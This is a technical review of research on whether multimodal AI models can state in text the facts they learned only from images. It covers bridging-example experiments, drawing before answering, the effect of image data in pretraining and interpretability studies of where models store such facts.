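| Count | 25 | 14 / 42 | 24 / 46 | 32 / 34 |
| Shape | 20 | 10 / 58 | 20 / 88 | 20 / 98 |
| Size | 50 | 24 / 60 | 40 / 24 | 68 / 98 |
| Flag stripes | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 62 | 0 / 0 |
| Jersey number | 0 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 72 | 0 / 88 |
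| Book title | 0 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 16 | 0 / 78 |
| Mean | 16.0 | 8.9 / 31.4 | 14.6 / 54.0 | 20.0 / 61.1 |

SenseNova-U1 drew the right number on 44 of 50 jerseys but could not state any of the numbers. The pattern is weaker in the averages, partly because the models did not learn some facts at all. For example, BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 never drew a flag correctly, so their scores of zero for stating the stripes are not evidence of modal aphasia.

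The comparison favours drawing in two ways. The researchers took each drawing prompt from the training set, so the model had already learned to follow its wording, while the typed question was new. They also scored drawn words more leniently. A drawn book title of more than ten letters could have up to three errors, but a written one had to match except for capitals and punctuation. Jersey numbers had to match exactly in both tests, so they give the fairest comparison in the table.

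### Does any of it transfer directly?

Li and colleagues conclude that generation training alone lets the models answer some of the questions, but their evidence is thin. Only SenseNova-U1 beats the chance baseline on average, with 70 right answers out of 350, compared with about 56 expected from guessing. The standard error of the total expected from guessing is about 6, so the model scored 2.3 standard errors above chance.

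Most of the surplus comes from the size category, in which SenseNova-U1 got 34 of 50 right, while a guesser would be expected to get 25. This is 2.5 standard errors above chance (the standard error is √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.5), and a guesser would do at least this well about 0.8% of the time. But three models and seven categories make 21 comparisons, and if all of them were pure guessing, the probability that at least one would look this good is about 15%. Nine of the 21 could hardly produce a lucky high score because their chance rate is about zero. Without them the probability is 9%, which is still too high to rule out luck. In the other six categories together, SenseNova-U1 got 36 right against an expected 31, a difference of about one standard error.

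BAGEL's results suggest that random guessing is an unreliable baseline. It had 31 right answers in total, about four standard errors below what guessing should give, including only 12 out of 50 on size. The questions are open-ended, so BAGEL probably gave many answers that were not among the possible ones, such as a colour that none of the fonts has. If the other models did this too, their true baseline is also lower than the table suggests, and SenseNova-U1's surplus is larger than it looks. Testing a copy of each model trained without the pictures would show the true baseline, but the experiment compares the models only with random guessing.

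### Bridging examples

The next stage of the experiment gives stronger evidence that models can state in text what they learned only from images. Li and colleagues divided each category into two halves of 25 entities. The models learned to draw all of them, but for one half they also trained on bridging examples. With badges, for instance, a model would learn to state the shapes of 25 and then answer questions about the other 25, whose shapes had appeared only in pictures.

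The researchers used two kinds of bridging example. Textual examples are written question-and-answer pairs, ten for each entity. In interleaved examples, the model reasons in words, draws the entity, comments on what the picture shows and then gives the answer, all in a single response. Models in the interleaved condition trained on both kinds. Each kind was a small part of the training data, and together they made up only 1% of the samples for GLM-Omni.

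The next table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages. Random guessing would get about 56 out of 350 right, or 28 out of 175.

| Training and test | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridging | 31 of 350 (8.9%) | 51 of 350 (14.6%) | 70 of 350 (20.0%) |
| Textual bridging | 27 of 175 (15.4%) | 22 of 175 (12.6%) | 49 of 175 (28.0%) |
| Interleaved bridging | 30 of 175 (17.1%) | 47 of 175 (26.9%) | 50 of 175 (28.6%) |
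| Interleaved bridging, drawing before answering | 36 of 175 (20.6%) | 72 of 175 (41.1%) | 61 of 175 (34.9%) |

The totals differ because the models without bridging appear to have answered questions about all 50 entities in each category. Their scores include 14%, 10% and 2%, which are possible with 50 questions but not with 25. Every score after bridging is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 questions. The comparison with the first row therefore involves different sets of entities, and the test half could be easier or harder than the whole. Category scores from the smaller set are also noisier. A score near 50% has a standard error of 7 points with 50 questions and 10 points with 25, so changes such as SenseNova-U1's fall from 20% to 8% on colour mean little.

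Some of the gains are too large for this to matter. After textual bridging, SenseNova-U1 gave the right shape for 17 of 25 badges, where guessing would average 5, and chose the larger country on all 25 maps. After interleaved bridging, GLM-Omni got 16 badges and 10 of 25 flags right, having got no flags right before. The training text did not state any of these answers.

A clue in the wording of the questions is unlikely to explain this result, although a model could learn such a clue from the bridging half and apply it to the other. All three models trained on the same facts, but BAGEL stayed close to chance on badges and maps, and GLM-Omni did no better than chance on maps. The improvements occurred where the model could draw the attribute well. SenseNova-U1 had drawn 98% of badges and maps correctly, and GLM-Omni 88% of badges and 62% of flags. Most plausibly, the models had stored the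 facts during generation training, and bridging taught them to put such facts into words. This also makes it more likely that SenseNova-U1's 34 out of 50 on size, before any bridging, reflected some real access to the pictures.

BAGEL's improvement from 8.9% to about 16% only brings it up to chance, so the improvement needs a different explanation. On maps, BAGEL went from 24% to 52%, which is what a model would score if it had learned to name one of the countries on the map but not to tell which is larger.

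Bridging did not help the models recall jersey numbers or book titles that were left out of the bridging half. All three models got 72% of the numbers and 76–96% of the titles right in that half, but 0% on the rest. One possible reason is the number of different answers. With 25 badges, a model can practise naming each of the five shapes several times, but 25 jerseys cover at most a quarter of the numbers from 0 to 99, and each book presumably has its own title. This cannot fully explain the results, because GLM-Omni drew 70% of the font colours correctly but named only 6 of 25 after interleaved bridging, even though there are only six colours.

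Li and colleagues report that interleaved bridging beats textual bridging on average in all three models, but the difference is only one right answer in SenseNova-U1 and three in BAGEL. Only GLM-Omni improved substantially, from 22 right answers with textual bridging to 47 with interleaved bridging. To find out which part of the interleaved examples was responsible, the researchers trained GLM-Omni on the same examples without the loss on the pictures, so that it no longer learned to draw within a response. Average accuracy fell from 26.9% (47 right answers) to 13.7% (24), almost the same as with textual bridging. Evidently the model had to practise drawing the picture in the middle of an answer, and reading sentences about it there was not enough. This is one run on one model, but a drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

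The researchers also asked whether a model is more likely to state a fact if it can draw it. This seems to be true of SenseNova-U1 after interleaved bridging, which stated 44% of the facts it drew correctly and 8% of those it did not. But the calculation pools all seven categories, and 45 of the model's 50 right answers were about badges and maps, which it draws almost perfectly. The difference may therefore show only that the model did well on those two categories in both tests. It gives little reason to think that a model is more likely to state a jersey's number if it can draw that jersey.

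### Drawing before answering

A unified model can also avoid the problem by generating an image of the answer during its reasoning and using that image as input for the rest of its response. Li and colleagues tested this with text-only questions on the models with interleaved bridging. In one example, SenseNova-U1 was asked for the jersey number of a fictional player named Dulmark. When it responded directly, it answered 69. When it generated an image first, it drew a dark blue jersey with a 31 on the back and correctly answered 31.

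This raised the average accuracy of all three models. GLM-Omni improved by far the most, from 26.9% to 41.1%. The models also got some jersey numbers right for the first time. BAGEL gave 1 of 25 correctly, SenseNova-U1 gave 5 and GLM-Omni gave 9. Drawing first lets a model recall the picture and then read the answer from it, instead of recalling the answer in words, which the models do poorly.

The gain is smaller than the models' drawing ability would suggest. Before bridging, SenseNova-U1 had drawn 88% of jersey numbers correctly, but it correctly answered only 20% of the questions about them when it drew first. It had drawn 78% of the book titles but still could not state any of them. This may be partly because the prompts differed. The drawing test used training captions that described the scene at length, and the caption for Dulmark's jersey mentioned an armchair, a pair of shoes and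 a bedroom window. A short question gives far fewer cues, and a model that learned the number together with all that detail may draw a different number without it. If so, the drawing scores overstate how much visual knowledge a user could reach with a simple request.

The models in this test had also practised the procedure during interleaved bridging, and an instruction alone may not work without that practice. In September 2025, Aerni and colleagues told ChatGPT to visualise each poster before describing it, and its descriptions still contained far more errors than its drawings. However, ChatGPT could not generate images while reasoning, so it had no picture to describe.

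The same method helps in the opposite direction. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* found that models often failed to draw facts that the researchers had changed in text. Retrieving the new fact before drawing improved accuracy by up to 18.6 percentage points. In both directions, a model that cannot use a fact in one modality may do better if it first produces the fact in the modality where it learned it.

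### Tests that supply a picture

In several other experiments, researchers train a model to draw and then ask it questions about a picture they supply. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about text-only recall. A model that fails has not connected what it draws with what it reads, so it seems unlikely to be able to describe the same thing from memory. Success is less informative, because the model may be reading the answer from the picture.

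Wang and colleagues taught about 100 new or altered associations to three unified models, BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Show-o. An altered association might link the phrase "microwave oven" to pictures of a rice cooker. They trained each model either to draw the association or to recognise it, then tested both abilities. Training one ability barely changed the other when the association replaced an old one. The transfer was somewhat greater, but still small, when the association was new. The test set had only about 20 items, but the failure seen in Janus-Pro and Harmon also appeared in these models, which have different designs.

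*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found the same for basic visual concepts in a larger experiment on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with coloured geometric objects. The researchers removed one concept at a time, such as the colour yellow, from the captions and questions but left it in the data used to train image generation. The models could then learn what yellow looks like only by drawing it from prompts that contained the word. The researchers then showed the models pictures and asked about the removed concept.

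For colours and shapes, accuracy was as low as in control models that had never encountered the concept. Spatial relations and sizes barely transferred, and only counting showed a slight benefit. This agrees with the paper's larger pretraining runs, in which adding generation data barely improved other abilities. In the reverse direction, models that had learned relations, sizes and counts from captions and questions drew them better than the controls did, but colours and shapes again did not transfer.

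The CLEVR test is in one way harder than the badge experiment. SenseNova-U1 could already output the word "triangle" when shown one, and only had to learn which badge was triangular. The CLEVR models were trained without captions or answers that would teach them to write "yellow" for a yellow object. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that text models answer with an item only if training has made them predict it, and this may also be true of the CLEVR models.

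The researchers then trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept, testing them every 200 steps. For colours and shapes, the models that had learned to draw the concept caught up faster on the questions. Their accuracy, averaged over this period, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than the controls'. They had therefore learned something useful from generation training, even though they could not use it at first. What they had learned is less certain, because the controls had never processed a yellow object or the word "yellow" in either kind of data. The other models may have benefited from familiarity with each of these rather than from a stored link between them.

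Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models*, obtained a more positive result when they kept a few training questions about the detail they had removed from the captions. Their pictures show a smartwatch with the time, battery level and a weather icon. They removed the weather from all captions and cut its share of the questions to 5%, or roughly 3,000 examples, but kept it in the drawing prompts. Models trained without generation had trouble naming the weather in a picture, while those that also learned to draw the watches did much better.

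The improvement seems to have come from the language model. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the visual tokens that cover the weather icon, and it identified the weather perfectly even in the models that could not name it. These models received the information but had not learned to connect it with the words, and generation training apparently supplied that connection. The benefit shrank when the researchers reversibly distorted the vectors of incoming pictures, which made them less like the vectors the model uses for drawing. The distortion hardly affected models that did not draw.

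This may help explain why BAGEL gained so little from bridging. It processes input images through one encoder and generates images in the format of another, whereas SenseNova-U1 uses pixels for both. With only three models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and BAGEL was also the worst at generating images that showed the facts.

The smartwatch questions work much like bridging examples, since a limited number of answered questions lets the model use what it has learned from drawing. A commercial unified model must get a lot of this practice by accident, because it trains on so many captions, questions and drawing prompts. ChatGPT still put Snape on the poster, even though GPT-5 presumably had far more of this practice than any model in these experiments.

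## What adding images to pretraining does to text-only performance

In recent pretraining runs, adding visual data slightly raised or lowered a model's scores on text-only tests. These small changes are weak evidence about whether a model can recall facts it learned only from images, because few, if any, of the test questions require such facts.

### Facts that people seldom write down

Researchers hoped that pictures might improve language models long before today's multimodal models. People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what every reader knows, so text rarely mentions the colour or shape of an ordinary orange. Researchers call this *reporting bias*. A photograph of an orange shows its colour anyway, so a model trained on pictures might learn the colours and sizes that text omits.

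In *Leveraging Visual Knowledge in Language Tasks*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2022) continued training BERT-base, an early text model, on 250,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. They then fine-tuned it on five sets of text-only questions that might require visual or physical common sense. In one set, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. Their main method was contrastive training, which makes the vectors of matching items more similar and those of mismatched items less similar. They trained one version of the model to match captions with pictures, and another, without pictures, to match each caption's vector with a slightly perturbed copy of itself. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets.

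| Further training of BERT-base | 64 examples per task | All examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 59.9% |
| Captions, contrastive | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| Captions and images, contrastive | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Captions and images, contrastive, with altered captions as extra examples | 48.4% | 60.1% |
| Captions, predicting hidden words | 47.0% | 60.6% |

With the same contrastive method, training on captions alone worked slightly better than training on captions with pictures. The altered captions improved the version with pictures, but with all the examples it still did no better than BERT trained on captions alone. On the questions about everyday tasks, training on general statements about the world raised BERT's accuracy the most, from 62.5% to 64.9%, while the best method that used pictures reached 64.1%. So text that states ordinary facts explicitly can make up for reporting bias at least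 as well as these pictures did. Every version also scored below the original BERT on a standard test of general language understanding.

None of the five sets tests colours or sizes separately, so BERT may have learned some of them from the pictures without much effect on its average score. A direct test would ask for the usual colours of many objects and compare accuracy on colours often mentioned in text with accuracy on those rarely mentioned. If the pictures helped, accuracy should rise most for the rarely mentioned colours. The experiment would still need a version trained on the captions alone, since a model could learn from a caption that a bus is red.

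*Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (Amariucai and Warstadt, 2024) tested whether images help a model learn language itself. Children learn to speak from at most 100 million words, while language models need billions, and the difference might be partly due to what children see. The researchers trained the multimodal model FLAVA eight times, on 10 million or 100 million words from Wikipedia, with zero to 4 million images. At 100 million words, it scored 71.3% on a grammar test without images and between 70.5% and 71.9% with them. On language understanding, it scored 70.4% without images and about 69% with them. The researchers call their results "largely negative" and report that earlier studies of word meaning and commonsense reasoning had mostly been negative too.

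However, this experiment could hardly have found any transfer of facts. When choosing the right caption for a picture from 1,000 options, the models were right 0.1% of the time, which is exactly chance. A FLAVA model trained on a larger dataset was right 32% of the time. The new models had apparently not learned to connect pictures with words, so they had no obvious way to put what the pictures showed into words. The researchers also ran each condition only once, which makes differences of about a point hard to interpret.

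### More images with the same amount of text

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports a much larger comparison. The researchers trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of web text and added 0, 12.5, 33, 75 or 200 billion visual tokens from captioned stock photographs. Because the amount of web text was fixed, models given more images trained for longer. The models have about 2.3 billion parameters and use separate feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process one position at a time) for text and images.

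The researchers measured text ability in two ways. One is average accuracy on 11 language benchmarks, which mostly use multiple-choice questions on reasoning and common sense but also include two sets of open-ended factual questions. The other is perplexity on text outside the training set:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

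As the researchers added image-understanding data, the benchmark average and perplexity both got slightly worse. They attribute this largely to the captions, which differ in style from ordinary web text. Image-generation data caused small fluctuations with no clear direction, whether or not the model received a caption as a prompt. Results were similar with three other ways of representing images. Transfer from text to images was much stronger, and adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved both image understanding and image generation.

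A developer with a fixed training budget has to replace some text with images, and losing the text hurts text-only performance more than adding the images does. In another set of runs, each with 1 trillion tokens, average accuracy on the language benchmarks was 48.1% when 90% of the tokens were text and 41.9% when 10% were. A comparison of multimodal models with and without a certain kind of image can therefore be misleading if the amount of text also differs.

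When visual data is introduced may also matter. The researchers trained 13.5-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, either mixing in visual data from the start or adding the same total amount only after 60% of training. The model with early mixing scored 52.9% on the language benchmarks, and the one with late mixing scored 51.8%. The researchers did not train a text-only model at this scale, so the comparison does not show whether either mixture was better for language than training without images.

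### From plain backgrounds to photographs

The same researchers then varied what the images contained. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion visual tokens, mostly by learning to generate images without a prompt. The seven kinds of image, in roughly increasing order of complexity, were plain coloured backgrounds, patterns such as stripes and checkerboards, random noise, snippets of web text rendered in various fonts, photographs of signs and posters, video frames, and natural photographs. The next table gives the change in text perplexity the paper reports for four of these, compared with a model trained on the text alone.

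| Images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

The paper plots the results for patterns, rendered text and photographed text but does not give exact numbers. The researchers describe the overall trend as a gradual change from benefit to harm as the images become more complex, but caution that their ordering of the images by complexity is only approximate.

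Their explanation is that training on a second modality helps the first in some general way, but both have to share the network's limited capacity. A plain background takes almost no capacity to learn, so the benefit dominates. Natural photographs take so much that the harm outweighs the benefit. This fits the order of the results, but limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation. When text and images shared all the layers, even plain backgrounds made perplexity worse by 0.272, and learning to fill a square with one colour seems unlikely to use up much of a network with more than a billion parameters. The two kinds of training may instead pull the shared weights in different directions.

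The result for plain backgrounds is the most useful one for image-only facts. Plain backgrounds improved perplexity more than noise did, although they contain nothing that could help a model predict web text, while photographs full of facts made it worse. The amount of knowledge in the images evidently does not explain these changes. Neither better nor worse perplexity is therefore evidence of whether facts learned from images have become available through text.

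The changes are also small. Perplexity was about 16 in the paper's longer runs with half text, so an increase of 0.075 would be about 0.5%. The researchers used the same random seed for all their experiments, which makes the comparisons cleaner but doesn't show how much perplexity would vary between repeated runs.

### Video without captions

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments a few months earlier, also largely at Meta. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. The visual data was raw video without text, captioned images from the web, or a mixture that also included video labelled with actions. They measured text ability only by perplexity, on web text similar to the training text and on Notes, an internal collection that is less similar.

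On web text, the model trained on video had the lowest perplexity, slightly below the text-only model's. The full mixture's was slightly above the text-only model's, and the model trained on captioned images had the highest. On Notes, all the multimodal models did somewhat worse than the text-only model, but ranked in the same order among themselves.

Like the later study, Tong and colleagues blame the captions. They measured how far three sets of captions were from the training text by comparing the average vectors that a separate model gave to samples of each. The distance was 0.196 for ordinary web captions, 0.215 for stock photograph captions and 0.286 for captions rewritten by an AI model. The sets further from the training text worsened perplexity more, especially on Notes. Three sets are very few for establishing a relationship, but the good result with video, which has no captions,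 also suggests that the captions are responsible.

The studies disagree about whether images without captions do any harm. Tong and colleagues conclude that the harm from multimodal training comes from captions and from architectures that share too much between text and images, not from vision itself. But in the later study, video frames made perplexity worse, and so did photographs, even though the model mostly learned to generate the photographs without text. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement, since the later models were trained on about a tenth as much text and video. It cannot explain all of it, because Tong and colleagues also trained models on up to 100 billion tokens each of web text and stock photographs, and the photographs slightly improved perplexity on web text and slightly worsened it on Notes.

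Differences this small can change sign when the architecture changes. At the largest compute budget Tong and colleagues compared, the multimodal model had a lower perplexity on web text than the text-only model (13.3 versus 13.6). When they switched to a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the network's feed-forward layers, the multimodal model had the higher perplexity (12.3 versus 12.0). The two studies share authors, data sources and much of their architecture, so their agreement that the effect is small is not independent confirmation.

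### Why a flat average can hide new facts

Suppose training on images lets a model recall, in text, 1,000 facts that appeared only in images, and a 10,000-question benchmark tests two of them. If the model used to get both wrong and now gets both right, its score rises by 0.02 percentage points.

Two models trained on different data will also differ on many questions for unrelated reasons. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, and it is equally likely to be either, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

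√(0.1 / 10,000) ≈ 0.32 percentage points,

about 16 times the gain from the two facts. To bring the gain up to two standard errors, the benchmark would need ten million questions with the same share of relevant ones.

Actual runs vary at least this much. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes nine 1-trillion-token runs in which half the tokens were text and only the balance between understanding and generation data changed. Average accuracy on the 11 language benchmarks ranged from 45.3% to 46.6%, with no clear trend. That 1.3-point range is more than 60 times the gain in the example.

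A benchmark may not contain even two relevant questions. People who write benchmarks for language models usually take the answers from text or common knowledge, and most of those answers will also appear somewhere in the training text. They have little reason to ask about the number on an obscure player's shirt if no document mentions it. Reporting bias therefore affects the tests as well as the training data.

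Perplexity is even less sensitive. Suppose one token in a million in the test text is the answer to one of the new facts, and the model's probability for it rises from 1/1,000 to nearly 1. The loss on that token falls by log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000069, which lowers a perplexity of 16 by about 0.0001. Photographs raised perplexity by 0.075, hundreds of times more.

The average score can also stay flat because a model lost some facts it had learned from text while gaining others from images. So these pretraining runs show that visual data neither greatly improves nor greatly damages general ability with text, but they are equally consistent with no transfer of individual facts and with the transfer of thousands.

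### A test that could detect them

To detect the new facts, researchers would have to base the questions on the images. They could plant the jersey numbers of 10,000 invented players in the pretraining images, keep the numbers out of all text, and ask a text-only question about each one. If the model could recall 1,000 of the numbers and guessed the rest with a 1% chance of being right, it would answer about 1,090 questions correctly. A model trained without these images would get about 100 right, with a standard error of about 10. The difference is about 100 standard errors, with the same number of new facts and questions as in the benchmark example. Even 30 recallable numbers would put the score about three standard errors above chance.

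The best control would be a second pretraining run with the same players and captions but different numbers in the pictures. Arvenbrock might wear 10 in one run and 23 in the other. If each model tended to give the number from its own pictures, neither a leak in the text nor a bias toward certain numbers could explain the result. The CLEVR experiments used a related control, with models that had never encountered the missing concept, but they tested understanding with a picture in the input.

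Researchers should also record the probability that each model assigns to the right number, which can rise well before its answer changes. They would still need to check that the models learned the numbers, using the usual drawing or recognition tests. If some players appeared in one picture and others in 100, the results would also show how often a number must be repeated in pretraining for a model to recall it, which the fine-tuning experiments could not.

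The jersey pictures would make up very little of the training data. At 256 tokens per picture, ten pictures of each player come to about 26 million tokens, or 0.05% of a visual budget of 50 billion tokens. Pretraining is the expensive part, but groups that already train matched models with different visual data could add the jerseys to runs they already plan to do.

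## Where a model stores what it learned from images

A model answers a text-only question using only the weights that process text. Models of one design therefore cannot recall what they learned from images when answering such questions, and no experiment is needed to show this.

Suppose a developer freezes the language backbone, including the table that turns words into vectors, and trains only a vision encoder and the adapter that connects it to the backbone. The encoder and adapter run only when the model is given an image, so its answer to a text-only question depends only on the backbone's weights, which training did not change. The model therefore gives every possible answer exactly the same probability as before training, however many pictures of Arvenbrock's jersey it has processed.

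Frozen, a 2021 model, is an early example of training only the vision encoder. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues left the language model unchanged because training it too, on about three million captioned images, lowered accuracy on their test of questions about pictures from 29.5% to 24.0%. They attribute the drop to how little captioned data they had compared with the text the language model had already learned from.

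Later adapter-based models, such as Qwen3-VL, often train the backbone as well. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) note in *Too Late to Recall* that LLaVA, a widely used family of open models, is fine-tuned end to end. Some recent designs, such as *SAVERA* (2026), still connect frozen vision and language models. The argument applies to them as long as none of the weights added for images also process text. In LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, training on images can change the answers to typed questions. Whether these models can answer a typed question about a fact they learned only from images depends on which weights store the fact and what input retrieves it.

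### How a typed name retrieves a fact

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the input, and a feed-forward part, which processes one position at a time. Researchers think the feed-forward parts hold much of a model's factual knowledge. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) treats the last matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. If k represents Canada, Wk might carry information about Ottawa.

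Much of the evidence comes from causal tracing, a method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) explains it with the prompt "The capital of Canada is".

1. Run the model normally and save its internal vectors and its probability for "Ottawa".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vector for "Canada", so that it no longer answers "Ottawa".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the one saved from the normal run. Do this for each position and layer in turn.

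The effect of a vector is the probability it restores:

effect = P_restored(Ottawa) − P_noisy(Ottawa).

If the probability is 80% in the normal run, 5% with noise, and 50% with noise and one vector restored, the effect of that vector is 45 percentage points, or 60% of the 75 points the noise removed.

According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the feed-forward parts of middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four language models. Large effects occur at the end of the subject's name in early to middle layers, mostly in the feed-forward parts, and where the model gives its answer in the upper layers, mostly in attention. This suggests that the name triggers a lookup, and attention later carries the result to the end of the question.

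Some papers call the lookup layers early and others call them middle, but they may mean much the same layers. Basu and colleagues use "middle" for layers 4 to 7 of a 32-layer model. Causal tracing shows which vectors are enough to restore an answer, but not which weights changed when the model learned the fact. This limit matters for image-only facts.

If this account is right, the model can answer "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" only if its feed-forward layers produce information about the number 10 when they process the typed name. This helps explain why portrait training did so badly on questions that started from a name. The name came last in that training, which therefore did little to teach the model to look anything up from it. In generation training the name comes first, and whatever the model looks up from it can help with the drawing.

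### Recognising a pictured subject too late

*Too Late to Recall* examines the lookup when a picture replaces the name, as in a question that shows the Perito Moreno Glacier and asks which country it is in. The model learned most such facts from text, so this is the reverse of recalling Arvenbrock's number. But the experiments show whether a picture and a name lead to the same stored knowledge, which affects transfer in both directions.

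Venhoff and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write a question about the subject of each. They counted a question only if the multimodal model could name the subject, and they compared that model's answer with the answer of a text model given the name. Of 14 multimodal models, 11 did worse from the picture. They then examined three LLaVA-style models with large drops and two models with little or no drop, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

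They first used attribution patching, a faster approximation to causal tracing. Instead of rerunning the model for every vector, it estimates each effect from a gradient G, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the vector h:

score = |Σ_d G_d (h_d in the normal run − h_d in the noisy run)|,

where d runs over the numbers in the vector. With typed names, all the models relied on early layers at the name and on middle to late layers at the end of the question. With pictures, Gemma and Qwen again used early layers, now at the visual tokens. The LLaVA models used only the later site.

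The researchers next trained simple classifiers to identify the pictured subject, out of 50 possibilities, from the vectors at the question's tokens. The classifiers were accurate at every layer in Gemma and Qwen, but in the LLaVA models they did poorly until the middle to late layers. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that LLaVA recognises the glacier only after the layers that would look up Argentina. The classifiers used only the question's tokens, so they cannot show whether the visual tokens contained the glacier's identity earlier. Even if they did, a late transfer to the question's tokens would leave fewer layers for a lookup there.

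To test whether the early lookup was what LLaVA lacked, the researchers took 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong and its original text model got right. They then copied the result of the lookup, the text model's early feed-forward outputs for the name, into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions.

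The comparison probably overstates the benefit. The researchers chose each position by estimating where the outputs would most favour the text model's answer, which was correct on all these questions, but they did not choose the random insertions this way. They also reported the range of layers that worked best. The result still suggests that LLaVA can use the outcome of an early lookup when it gets one, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

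Reasoning in words provides some further support. When the researchers asked the models to describe the picture and identify its subject before answering, most improved more than the corresponding text models did. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, close to its text model's 72%. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is in its input as text and can trigger the usual lookup. But LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attributed to less structured answers.

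Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the amount of multimodal training explains the difference, since Qwen2.5-VL trained on over 4 trillion tokens and Gemma-3 learned from images during pretraining. But the five models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot establish this. If it is true, a model with extensive multimodal training should also be better at recalling facts from pictures when given only names, because pictures and names would both lead to the same early layers. Wen and colleagues' portrait experiment used a smaller Gemma-3, so it may have tested a favourable case. Repeating it with an early LLaVA model would show whether late recognition reduces transfer.

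### An apparent contradiction

Basu and colleagues also traced questions about pictures in LLaVA-7B and found the largest effects in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 4. This is even earlier than layers 4 to 7, where they found the largest effects for typed names in a text model with the same kind of backbone. At first sight, this conflicts with late recognition.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers disrupted the model. LLaVA represents a picture with 576 visual tokens, and adding noise to all of them made the answer hard to restore. So they left the picture intact and changed the question. For example, they kept a picture of the Space Needle but replaced "Which city is this building located in?" with a question about the Taj Mahal. They then copied vectors from the original run into the altered one.

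Restoring an early vector at the words "this building" makes the question refer to the picture again, so later layers can identify the building. We would therefore expect a large early effect whether LLaVA recognises the Space Needle in layer 2 or layer 20, and the two studies can both be right.

Basu and colleagues also changed LLaVA's answers by editing the last matrix of a single early feed-forward layer. On about 450 questions it had answered wrongly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when they paraphrased the question. Editing an early layer worked better than editing a middle or late one. LLaVA's early layers can therefore store a new fact about a pictured subject, even if ordinary training does not store many such facts there.

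All of these tests used questions about pictures. To test text-only recall, researchers could make the same edit and then ask about the building by name, without showing a picture. If the model gave the new answer, the picture and the name would have to produce vectors at the edited layer that are similar enough for the edit to affect both.

### What happens when a picture changes shared weights

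A short calculation shows why similar vectors matter. Suppose training on a picture gives a feed-forward matrix W the input k. One step of gradient descent changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η δ kᵀ,

where η is the step size and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Later, a typed question gives the same matrix a different input q. The change in its output is

ΔW q = −η (k · q) δ.

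k · q measures how closely the two inputs point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, it is zero, and what the model learned from the picture has no effect on the typed question at this layer, even though both use the same matrix. The effect is greatest when they point the same way. The formula is only a guide, because real training takes many steps and also changes the other layers, which determine k and q. But it shows how learning a fact from a picture can change a weight that text also uses without changing the answer to a typed question about that fact.

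In the LLaVA models, the vectors from images start out very different from those for words. Venhoff and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average absolute value was 0.06 to 0.08. That average covers all pairs of visual tokens and words, though, and most of those pairs are unrelated.

Image and text vectors become more alike further into the network. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 COCO pictures and their captions through LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. In the intermediate layers, a picture's vector was more similar to its own caption's vector than to that of another picture's caption. The researchers propose that models process different kinds of input in a shared space, where inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors.

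In a simpler test, they gave LLaVA pictures of a single colour and found the word in its whole vocabulary whose output vector was closest to each visual token. In some intermediate layers, it was the right colour word more than 20% of the time. They also replaced the visual tokens for one colour in Chameleon with vectors made from another colour's word. This could change the model's answer to the new colour when they asked what was in the picture, so the similarity affects the model's answers as well as the arrangement of its vectors.

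These results make transfer plausible for common properties. A model that represents a red shirt much like the word "red" should need little extra training to name the colour. But a picture can be closer to its own caption than to a random one even when the picture and its caption share only a small part of their vectors. A shared vector for "red" or "10" also does not connect either to Arvenbrock, so the model must also learn an association that it can retrieve from his name.

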